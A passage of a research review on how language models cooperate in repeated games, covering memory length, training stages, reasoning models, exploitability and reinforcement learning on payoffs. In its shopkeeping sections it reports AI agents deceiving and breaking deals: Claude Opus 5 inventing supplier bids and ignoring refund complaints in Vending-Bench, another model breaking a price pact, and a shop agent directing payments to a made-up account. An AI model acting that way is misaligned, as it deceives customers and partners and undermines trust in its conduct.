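| OLMo 3 | 2% | 0% | 1% | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 1% | 4% | 3% | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |

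Three base models cooperated nearly all the time, here and in most of the other games. This does not show that they reciprocate. Copies that almost never defect produce a record with almost no defections, so showing them 40 rounds instead of 2 gives them nothing new to react to. Their history effect is close to zero whether they would forgive a defection or retaliate for ever.

The base models may not have been responding to the game. SmolLM2's base model cooperated in at least about 99% of its decisions in every game for which *CoopShift* reports results by model family, except the traveler's dilemma, where its claims averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. *CoopShift* partly reuses the experimental framework of *The Memory Curse*, in which the first label means contributing in the public goods game and the last label means the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma. If *CoopShift* kept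 those labels, a model that just preferred the first label would produce both the high cooperation and the low claims.

The main finding is weaker without these three families. In the other four, the extra decline compared with base averages about 5 points after demonstrations and 6 at the final stage, but with so few families both intervals easily include zero. InternLM2 shows the opposite pattern, since the longer history reduced cooperation more in its base model than in either later version.

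### Demonstrations lower cooperation and make it depend more on payoffs

After training on demonstrations, average cooperation with 40 rounds visible was below the base level in all six games. In the donation game it fell from about 54% to 14%, and the three model families that started near 100% account for about nine-tenths of that fall. In the public goods game the average fell from 58% to 38%, but three families cooperated more after training on demonstrations. Even so, these averages fit poorly with the popular idea that models cooperate because their developers train them to be helpful.

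Trained models cooperated less on average than base models, but their cooperation depended more on the payoffs. Liu and colleagues varied how much each contributed unit returned to every player in the public goods game, from 0.8 down to 0.4. Across that range, the fitted cooperation rate fell by 3 points in the base models and by 10 points both after training on demonstrations and at the final stage. In the assurance game, where a joint project succeeds only if enough players join, the fitted rate did not fall in the base models, but it fell by 8 points after demonstrations and by 12 at the final stage. In the donation game, payoffs hardly affected cooperation at any stage.

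The demonstrations differed in content between model families, and no developer designed them to teach play in repeated games. The comparison can't show which examples caused the change.

### Self-play exaggerates small differences in the rule

Because self-play changes an agent and its partners together, a small change in how the agent responds to its partner can produce a larger change in cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates 95% of the time after its partner cooperated and 20% of the time after its partner defected. In a long match against a copy of itself, its cooperation rate x satisfies x = 0.95x + 0.20(1 − x), so x is 80%. If the 95% rate drops to 90% and the agent forgives defection as often as before, cooperation falls to 67%, a drop of 13 points.

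To get around this, Liu and colleagues also gave different checkpoints identical records and asked for a single decision. For the public goods game, they took real records from earlier matches and either showed or hid them. When the prompt mentioned a 99% chance of another round, seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in the demonstration-trained models and by 22 in the final versions. When the prompt called this the last round, the drops were 16 and 12 points, which reverses the order of the two stages, but the interval for that reversal includes zero. The test left out the base models, so it can't confirm the largest difference found in self-play, which was between the base and demonstration-trained models.

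Models reacted to the record even in a final round, when keeping the unit always earned more, whatever the others had done before. They were apparently responding to past behaviour itself, and not only protecting future earnings.

### Preference training looks better in one-shot tests

Most of the final versions had gone through direct preference optimization, but InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and DeepSeekMath's last stage rewarded work on mathematics. In the public goods game, the final versions contributed 9 points more than the demonstration-trained ones in single decisions with no history, but 1 point less in repeated play with 40 rounds visible. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, they went from 3 points above the demonstration-trained versions to 7 points below. All seven families moved in that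 direction. Testing a model only on single decisions would therefore suggest that preference training had made it more cooperative.

Some evidence suggests that preference training makes cooperation depend more on the prospect of future rounds. In the common-pool game, players choose between taking a little and taking a lot from a shared resource. Given identical records, models showed more restraint when told that another round was 99% likely than when told there would be none. The difference was 6 points in base models, 14 after training on demonstrations and 25 at the final stage. Reciprocity should make models more restrained when another round is likely, since other players can return the restraint only in a later round. But the same change of instructions had little average effect in the public goods game, and in the traveler's dilemma it made claims less cooperative, most of all at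 the final stage.

### How a long record wears down cooperation

The original memory-curse experiments used seven finished models, the largest of which was GPT-OSS-120B. Copies of each model played the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game for up to 500 rounds, reasoning in writing before every move. Liu and colleagues varied the number of visible past rounds from 0 to 80 and ran each setting three times.

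Cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The declines between a 2-round and an 80-round window range from 3 points, for Mistral-7B in the trust game, to 85 points, for GPT-OSS-120B in the same game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 92% to 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 97% to 85% for Mistral-7B. The other five models cooperated in practically every round at every window from 1 to 80. As with the base models above, their matches contained almost no defections for the window to include.

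In the proposed explanation, a model defects once, perhaps by chance, and its partner retaliates. Both moves soon drop out of the prompt if the window is short, but a long window keeps them there for dozens of rounds. The model can then cite them as reasons for distrust or simply continue the pattern, and further defections fill the record.

An experiment with falsified records supports this account. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, the researchers replaced the oldest 78 with invented mutual cooperation and left the latest 2 unchanged. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. The prompt still showed 80 rounds, so the length of the record alone can't explain the decline. The result also shows that these models don't follow tit-for-tat or any other rule based only on the last round or two.

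Matches between agents with different memory windows help separate the effect of an agent's rule from the effect of its partner's. When a Llama 4 Scout agent that saw 80 rounds of history played the trust game with a copy that saw 2, the long-memory agent cooperated 28 percentage points less often than the copy. Since the long-memory agent had the more cooperative partner, its partner's behavior can't explain the gap.

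As the window grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became much rarer in the written reasoning, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. This looks more like a declining focus on future cooperation than a growing focus on past betrayals. However, the written reasoning may not reflect what determines the move.

### Remedies for the memory curse

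The simplest remedy is to show the agent fewer past rounds. In a public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent that saw only 2 rounds cooperated 33 percentage points more often than the two copies it was playing against, which saw 80. Whether this is an improvement depends on the partners, because forgetting a defection also helps a partner that defects on purpose. Falsifying the record is worse in this respect, because the agent can no longer see that a partner has been exploiting it.

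Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B by training a small add-on on reasoning from the public goods game. They selected passages that dwelt on long-term consequences, regardless of the final move, but 98% of these passages ended in cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, the tuned model's cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in the public goods game. It also rose in games that were not in the training data, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. With some shorter windows, between an eighth and a quarter of traveler's dilemma runs still collapsed into defection.

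The transfer to other games suggests that the model learned more than a preference for one action label. But these results come from self-play, and an agent that always cooperates would produce them too. Training on examples that nearly all end in cooperation could plausibly produce such an agent. The tuning raised cooperation, possibly by making it no longer depend on what the other player does.

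### Reasoning models in single decisions

Models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and similar tasks often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Two studies from 2025 concluded that such models cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in one-round games, each pair with one reasoning model and one without reasoning. Each figure in the table is the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

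| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it is the same model with a feature switched off and on, whereas the models in the other pairs also differ in their training. It shows by far the smallest drop among the pairs that cooperated to begin with. In another test, GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when it worked through the game in 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have steered the answer as well as lengthened the reasoning.

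One-round games measure only how much an agent cooperates, because nobody can return a favour in them. An agent that reciprocates perfectly in repeated games but cares only about its own score would defect in every one-round trial, just like an agent that always defects.

### Reasoning models in groups

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a very high rate and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on and o1 contributed more, so both models responded somewhat to the others. In groups with two of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

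In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a 15-round game. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and one whose members could not. It then contributed up to 20 tokens. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never gave 5 or less. The reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 tokens or less in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview in 51%.

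More reasoning didn't steadily reduce contributions, though. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure and the result for o1-preview each come from a single run in which behaviour swung widely.

The design also leaves little room for reciprocity between individuals. The program gave every agent a new identifier in each round, so agents couldn't recognise a partner that had helped or cheated earlier and could respond only to the group as a whole. The pool multiplied contributions by 1.6, so an agent in a group of seven got back about a quarter of each token it gave. Free-riding under these conditions is weak evidence of how a model treats a single partner it meets repeatedly.

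### Reasoning models with generous and extortionate partners

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested that case directly. In October 2026 they reported on 20-round prisoner's dilemmas between language models and scripted partners. The generous script always rewarded cooperation and often tolerated defection. The extortionate script cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worth the agent's while, and kept the larger share of the gains. The researchers also varied the partner's stated reputation and the facial expression that the model saw after each round.

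Three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and in 18% with extortionate ones. An overall average of about 54% would obscure this difference. The 73-point gap is strong evidence of conditional cooperation, since the partners' scripts were the only systematic difference between the conditions.

The 18% is also notable because an agent that only maximized its own points would give in to an extortionate strategy of this kind. In theory, the strategy links the two scores, so that over a long match an agent earns more by cooperating more, even though the extortionist gains more still. These models mostly did not give in, which lost them some points but made extortion unprofitable.

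The models' cooperation depended on the partner's reputation as well as its moves. It averaged 62% with partners that had a good reputation and 42% with partners that had a bad one, even though both followed the same scripts. The models also differed in the last round. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 final rounds, Gemini 3 Flash in 55 and GPT-5.2 in none. GPT-5.2 could therefore cooperate with a generous partner for 19 rounds and still exploit it in the twentieth.

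Reasoning may not have produced this conditionality, since Claude 3.5 was already a strongly conditional cooperator without a reasoning mode. De Melo and colleagues ran the same experiment on Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. They report that the newer models give more weight to the partner's strategy, but their figures show this only for Google. They measure the weight by partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the variation a factor explains with the variation left unexplained. It rose from 0.32 to 0.86 between the two Gemini models, stayed at about 0.95 for Anthropic and fell from 0.72 to 0.69 for OpenAI.

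A control game gives clearer evidence of improvement. The researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying a partner that had defected. The reasoning models cooperated every time. At the minimum thinking effort, they defected only once, which suggests the improvement came largely from training and did not need long deliberation. The researchers acknowledge that the two generations also differ in size, data and safety training.

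### Lower cooperation or sharper conditions

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Reasoning models defect in single rounds and among anonymous group members, where cooperation can't earn them anything from a particular partner, but they cooperate with a generous partner over 20 rounds, where that partner can return the cooperation. GPT-5's answers to Pal and colleagues' questions fit this pattern.

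The best test of this reading is to switch written reasoning on and off in the same model, as *The Memory Curse* does. In the prisoner's dilemma with no visible history, five of the seven models earned all or nearly all of the payoff for mutual cooperation when they answered without reasoning. When they reasoned first, those five cooperated between 3% and 82% of the time. When the prompt showed a single past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time even with reasoning. Reasoning reduced cooperation only when an agent could not see what its partner had done, as we would expect if reasoning sharpens a model's conditions for cooperating.

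Other games in the same study fit this pattern less well. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 7% with it. The researchers chose that example because it was the game with the largest penalty for that model, and some cases show the opposite. Gemma 3 12B earned the payoff of a group that never contributes in most of its public goods games without reasoning, but with reasoning it cooperated in 53% of decisions even at the longest window. Depending on the game, reasoning can make cooperation depend on a visible partner and a likely future, or lead a model to treat a long record of old defections as a reason to defect again.

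### One model followed through reasoning training

Only one of the seven model families in *CoopShift* lets us examine reasoning training step by step. NVIDIA started from Alibaba's base model Qwen3-8B and published six successive versions of Nemotron-Cascade. The table gives average cooperation in the six two-option games for all seven checkpoints.

| After this stage | Single decision | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
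|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| Demonstrations | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| Human-preference rewards | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Instruction-following rewards | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Mathematics rewards | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Programming rewards | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Software-repair rewards | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

With 40 rounds visible, cooperation rose slightly at the mathematics stage, where it should have dropped if rewards for solving problems taught a model to free-ride. The two later stages lowered it by 1 or 2 points each, which is within the variation between runs. Rewards for following instructions, one stage before mathematics, had a larger effect, raising cooperation by 17 points and making it less conditional. In the five games where all players have the same role, the fitted response to worse payoffs shrank from 13 points to 1 at that stage,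 and it was back at 13 after the programming stage. However, the demonstrations for this family already included worked reasoning, so reasoning may have had some effect at the second stage, where cooperation fell.

This comparison covers one small model, and the frontier models companies would deploy are far larger. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release intermediate checkpoints of their leading models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 could come from reasoning training, different demonstrations or changes to preference training. The same uncertainty applies to the difference between forgiving and unforgiving models in Affonso's data.

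## Whether training for helpfulness makes models easy to exploit

Developers train assistants to satisfy their users, and some researchers suspect that this also makes the models easy to exploit. The argument is that training rewards a model for accommodating people, the model carries this habit into games and deals, and it then keeps cooperating however its partner behaves, so a self-interested partner can gain by defecting. Any of these steps could fail on its own. A model might flatter its users and still retaliate against defectors, or it might forgive defectors too rarely for them to gain by defecting.

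### Pleasing the user and pleasing the partner

There is good evidence that training can make assistants too accommodating. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model was praising ordinary messages and abandoning correct positions under slight pressure (Jeong, *M-CARE*, 2026). Sharma and colleagues had already found this tendency, called sycophancy, in several families of assistants in 2023. They traced it partly to the human judgments used in preference training, which favoured agreeable-sounding answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites their work and suggests sycophancy as one possible reason language-model negotiators concede too early.

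It is less clear that the habit should carry over to a partner in a game. In most experiments, the user is whoever wrote the prompt, which asks the model to collect points, and the partner is a third party. A model that followed its user's instructions would try to score well, even if that meant leaving the partner worse off.

Some of the answers Pal and colleagues collected fit this reading. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their questions, Claude Sonnet 4 switched from the Forgiver strategy to defecting in all 250 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and then in just 12 and 15 of 50 answers, respectively. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept cooperating with cooperators. The original prompt had already described the points as the model's reward, so the new sentence changed only the emphasis. If the first three models had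 a trained habit of accommodating the other player, a mild instruction from the user overrode it.

### Cooperation with strangers

Reciprocity gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a partner it will never meet again, so changing the partner every round can test whether the agent cooperates without expecting anything in return. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, ran this test on five small open models. Each model played 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 rounds after learning that its partner would keep changing. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, the same as in an earlier experiment with people.

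The human participants cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon's stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 and Phi (28% to 50%) cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.

These models did not adjust to the change of partners as people did, but that doesn't mean they would tolerate defection. Qwen scored exactly 300 points in each condition, or 3 per round, which is possible only if its partner also cooperated every time, so it never faced a defection. When partners changed, the prompt also omitted any record of how a particular partner had behaved, so the agents had no conduct to respond to. The cooperative option was always "Blue" and came first in the prompt, so a model that simply preferred the first option would have produced the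 same record. Gao and Raffo tested no base models, so their results can't show whether helpfulness training was responsible.

Some older models kept cooperating with partners that mostly defected. Fontana and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds when its partner defected more than half the time. Llama 2 drifted back to cooperating with a constant defector when the prompt showed the whole match, but kept defecting to the end when the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. Difficulty with long prompts would explain this difference better than a trained urge to accommodate, which shouldn't depend much on how many rounds the model sees. Fontana and colleagues mention this difficulty as a possible cause, alongside a preference for positive concepts.

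### How much a constant defector earns

At the standard payoffs, a constant defector averages 1 + 4c points a round, where c is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates anyway. Steady cooperation would have earned 3 points a round, so constant defection earns more only if c is above 1/2.

In the long run, c depends only on how the agent responds to CD and DD. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 13 of 50 answers after CD and 28 of 50 after DD, so c = 0.26c + 0.56(1 − c). Solving this gives c = 0.43 and an average payoff of 2.72 for the defector.

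The next table does this for all five strategies that Pal and colleagues inferred. The last column uses another of their games, in which a player gives up much more by cooperating. Its payoffs T, R, P and S are 19, 10, 9 and 0, so the defector averages 9 + 10c, compared with 10 for mutual cooperation. The values of c in that column come from new answers the models gave for that game.

| Model | c, standard game | Defector's average | Model's average | Defector's average, costlier game |
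|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.30 | 2.18 | 0.70 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 2.72 | 0.57 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 12.2 |

In the standard game, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are exactly at the break-even point, so a partner could defect against them without lowering its own score. Defection lowers their average to 0.5 points a round, compared with the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

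The break-even result also depends on the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 also played Forgiver in the game where cooperation cost more, cooperating with a constant defector every other round, and the defector averages 14 in that game instead of 10. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 became less lenient when cooperation cost more, but not enough to make defection unprofitable. GPT-4o never cooperates with a constant defector in either game. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't when cooperation costs more, but it was hardly cooperative in that game to begin with, since it opened with a defection in 45 of 50 answers.

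Claude Sonnet 4 can therefore be exploited when cooperating means giving up a lot of payoff, even though it defected every time after a partner had just exploited it. It is vulnerable because it tries cooperating again after a single round of mutual defection, however much payoff it stands to lose.

### Making a model more agreeable

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) used contrasting prompts to find a direction corresponding to agreeableness in the internal activity of Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, a 12-billion-parameter model. They then changed the model's agreeableness directly by pushing its activity in that direction while it played ten-round matches against simple scripts.

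Without steering, the model's median rate of cooperation with a partner that always defected was zero, and it retaliated every time a randomly playing partner defected. When steered towards agreeableness, it cooperated with the constant defector 44% of the time and retaliated against 25% of the random partner's defections. Two agreeable agents together served 60% fewer years in prison (the game's penalty) than two unsteered ones, but agreeable agents tended to do worst individually.

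Even so, a partner that always defected would have done worse than one that always cooperated. Each player serves one year per round if both cooperate and three if both defect, while a player that defects on a cooperator serves none. Against an agent that cooperates 44% of the time, a constant defector serves 0.56 × 3, or about 1.7 years per round, compared with one year for cooperating. Alternating between defection and cooperation would do better than constant defection. The partner serves nothing in the first round, then one year in the second if the agent forgives and five if it retaliates. At a 25% retaliation rate, the second round averages two years, which equals the total for cooperating in both rounds. By this rough estimate, which assumes the agent always cooperates again after the partner does, the steered model was at the threshold where exploiting it would start to benefit the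 partner.

Instructions can make a model much easier to exploit. When "Be a saint" was added to the questions, four of the five models Pal and colleagues tested cooperated in every answer, so a constant defector would earn the maximum of 5 points a round. One of the four was GPT-4o, which otherwise gives a defector only 1 point. The fifth model, Llama 3.3, still retaliated. A request to think about fair outcomes left Claude Sonnet 4 at the break-even point but made Gemini 2.5 Pro so forgiving that a constant defector would average 4.85 points.

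Both experiments confirm that a sufficiently kind agent can be exploited, but they give little reason to think that ordinary helpfulness training produces one. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct and GPT-4o, both assistants, retaliated reliably until the researchers intervened.

### Shopkeeping and haggling

The habit of accommodating users should be most likely to carry over to running a shop, where customers talk to the agent directly, as users talk to an assistant. In June 2025 Anthropic's *Project Vend* described how Claude Sonnet 3.7 had run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube, and it priced other metal cubes below cost. After an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering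 them again within days.

Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the agent too willing to grant requests. Some of its failures don't fit that explanation and look more like general weaknesses in running a business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind, although accepting would have both pleased the customer and made a profit. The agent also told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

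A second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) described newer Claude models that had better tools and had to check prices and delivery times before each quote. Weeks with losses mostly disappeared. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic still suspects that many of the problems came from helpfulness training, and reports that procedures and firmer prompts fixed several of them. The improvement is hard to interpret because the models had also changed and employees had grown tired of pressing for deals.

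OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of over $1,000 across the project's offices and newsrooms. Some of the people involved made false statements, so not all of the losses can be attributed to the models being accommodating.

Haggling between agents gives a cleaner comparison of the effects of friendliness and skill. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, some of whom had asked for friendly negotiation and others for aggressive tactics. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, the price received or the price paid. The choice of model did affect prices, which had a median of $12. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the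 smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer.

In this market, a weak negotiator cost its owner more than a polite one did. But the employees chose their own instructions and the market was not especially hostile, so a friendly agent might still do badly against a determined exploiter.

Training on the results of negotiations makes models firmer. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models learned to reject poor offers and to concede mainly on terms of little value to them. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its 30-billion-parameter model captured more than twice the share of the gains from trade that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. It also continued to perform well against hostile counterparts, while general-purpose reasoning models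 often collapsed. Assistants may start out too soft, but these results don't establish that, because a model that had never practised haggling would improve in the same way.

The same ambiguity appeared in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a test based on the board game Diplomacy, in which one defector could exploit the other language-model players. They kept attributing peaceful motives to attackers, which looks like excessive goodwill, but they also failed to move their units to defend against plausible attacks, which looks like poor play.

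### Trained models that cooperate less

Liu and colleagues found that trained models mostly cooperate less than their base models, whereas they should cooperate more if helpfulness training caused indiscriminate cooperation. In the six two-option games with 40 rounds visible, average cooperation across the seven model families was below the base level in 66 of 68 payoff settings after training on demonstrations, and in 64 of 68 at the final stage.

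This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears, because three of the base models may have been choosing the first option regardless of the game. Training that teaches such a model to read the payoffs will lower its cooperation even if it also makes the model kinder. Nemotron-Cascade provides some evidence for the hypothesis, since rewards for following instructions made its cooperation higher and less conditional. But rewards based on human preferences, which are closer to what people usually mean by helpfulness training, lowered cooperation in matches with a long visible history.

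Training for helpfulness evidently isn't enough to make a model cooperate regardless of how its partner behaves. Several recent assistants hardly cooperate at all, like GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's matches, or cooperate mainly with generous partners, like the reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested.

Newer models have also behaved very differently as shopkeepers. In one version of Vending-Bench, a simulation by the evaluation company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a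 minimum price and soon sold below it. The instructions told each model to make more money than the others, so this ruthlessness may itself be a way of pleasing the user.

Results from an earlier model suggest that better conduct could reduce performance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse in the simulation but showed no deceptive behaviour, unlike several of its predecessors. The model also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can draw floor plans from photographs. Good conduct can't explain that result, so weaker general ability may account for part of the drop in the simulation.

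### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

None of these studies changes only the reward for being accommodating. An experiment that did would start from one base model and one set of demonstrations, then use preference training to make two versions. Both would be trained on the same questions and candidate answers, with the same number of comparisons. The preference labels would favor the more accommodating answer for one version and the firmer answer for the other, with accuracy matched between them. The data would include no games or bargaining, so any effect on play would have to carry over from training on other tasks. Repeating the experiment with several base models would show whether the result was peculiar to one of them.

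Before any match, the researchers would check that both versions understood the rules equally well, as Fontana and colleagues did with their quizzes. They would then show both versions identical records of past play, with the same payoffs, stated goal and chance of another round, and shuffle the labels of the options. If the hypothesis is right, the accommodating version will cooperate more after its partner has defected (CD and DD). If it cooperated more only after its partner had cooperated, training would have made it better at reciprocating without making it easier to exploit.

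Live matches against partners that always cooperate, always defect or alternate between the two would show whether any extra forgiveness was large enough to exploit.

The researchers would also vary how the partner communicates with the model. In one condition, the partner's moves would appear only in the record of the game. In the other, the partner would write to the model directly, as customers did in Anthropic's shop. If the two versions differed only in the second condition, that would mean that models accommodate whoever is talking to them, and that matches without conversation do not reveal the problem.

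## Why reinforcement learning on game payoffs tends to teach defection

Reinforcement learning on a game's payoffs directly changes how a model plays, whereas general post-training does so only as a side effect. In most experiments so far, language models trained on payoffs have learned to defect, even though cooperating earns more over a long match with a partner that reciprocates. One reason is that training often credits a move only with the payoff of its own round. Another is that when both players are learning, neither player's training accounts for how its moves change what the other learns.

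### One pass through the training loop

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model from Google, to play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each round, the prompt described the game and gave both players' previous moves. The model answered with a single token, C or D, and scored −1 for anything else.

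After five parallel matches of 20 rounds, the training program adjusts a small add-on to the model's weights to make the moves that earned higher payoffs more likely. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can shift the model's probabilities. The updated model then plays the next matches, and the cycle repeats a few hundred times.

Suppose that both agents start out cooperating 80% of the time, whatever happened in the previous round. Cooperating then earns 2.4 points on average and defecting earns 3.4. The agent's overall average, which serves as the baseline, is 2.6. Defecting scores 0.8 above it and cooperating 0.2 below, so the update makes defection more likely. The partner also learns to defect more, which lowers the agent's score, but at these payoffs defecting still earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating. Both agents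 therefore keep shifting toward defection until they always defect and each earns 1 point a round, down from 2.6.

### What each learner's update leaves out

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected scores of an agent and its partner, whose weights are θ₁ and θ₂. The agent's update follows ∂J₁/∂θ₁, the change in its score when its own weights move and its partner's stay fixed. But the partner is also learning, and its weights move along ∂J₂/∂θ₂. This gradient depends on θ₁, because the agent's play determines which of the partner's moves score well, and the agent's own gradient has no term for that dependence.

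A defection can therefore hurt the agent in two ways. The partner may retaliate later in the same match, which lowers the defection's credit if that credit includes payoffs from those rounds. The partner's training may also make it less cooperative in future matches, but by then the program has finished crediting the defection, so this loss never counts against it.

An agent that retaliates against exploitation may give up points now, while its partner's training gradually makes the partner less exploitative. The agent's own training never rewards it for that improvement. Researchers call this kind of training naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, because each agent maximises its own reward and treats the other learner as a fixed part of the environment. Some newer algorithms partly account for an agent's effect on its partner's learning.

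### Defecting against tit-for-tat

A scripted partner doesn't learn, so when an agent trains against one, its moves have consequences only within the match. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO against tit-for-tat, using the same payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and showing the model one past round. They mainly studied moral rewards, but also trained an agent on the game's payoffs alone, and it learned to defect.

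Defecting against tit-for-tat is a mistake in a long match. An agent that cooperates gives up 1 point in the current round, whatever tit-for-tat does. But its cooperation also makes tit-for-tat cooperate in the next round, which adds 3 points to the agent's score whatever the agent does then. If the next round counts with weight γ, cooperating is better when γ is above 1/3. The same threshold applies to an agent considering alternating between the two moves, and to one that has just defected and could restore cooperation. A short memory can't be the obstacle, because the best strategy is to cooperate every time, which requires no memory.

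The most likely explanation is that training gave no weight to later rounds. When developers train language models with PPO, they typically treat each answer as a separate episode that earns an immediate reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the default version in TRL, a popular training library, works only this way, and that they had to write their own to credit moves across a match. When the discount factor γ is zero, retaliation by a tit-for-tat opponent has no effect on what the agent learns. If this is what happened, the agent learned the best strategy for a one-round game, and its defection is little evidence about what payoff training would teach if rewards from later rounds counted.

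### Why longer credit isn't enough for two learners

Garcia Segura and colleagues did not discount later payoffs in the 20-round match, but their pairs of naive learners still ended in mutual defection. Five trained pairs each played 100 test matches, and both agents averaged 1.00 points a round. The result was the same when one learner also saw a running count of the match's earlier outcomes.

Longer credit favours cooperation only if the partner responds to the agent's cooperation. If the partner looks only at the agent's last move, cooperating raises the chance that the partner cooperates next time from its forgiveness rate, f, to its reciprocation rate, r. This gains the agent an average of 3(r − f) points next round but loses it 1 point now. Cooperating therefore gives a net gain only if r exceeds f by more than 1/3, even when the next round counts in full. The friendly agents in the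 earlier example cooperate 80% of the time after either move, so r equals f, and each would train the other to defect however long the credit lasted.

Even two agents that start out as reciprocators may not stay that way. While the gap is above 1/3, each earns more by cooperating in every situation, including right after its partner has defected, so training raises f along with r. If f rises enough to bring the gap below 1/3, defecting earns more. In this simplified model, payoff training can weaken the retaliation that made cooperation worthwhile, though slowly if defections are rare.

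### Greedy play in three games

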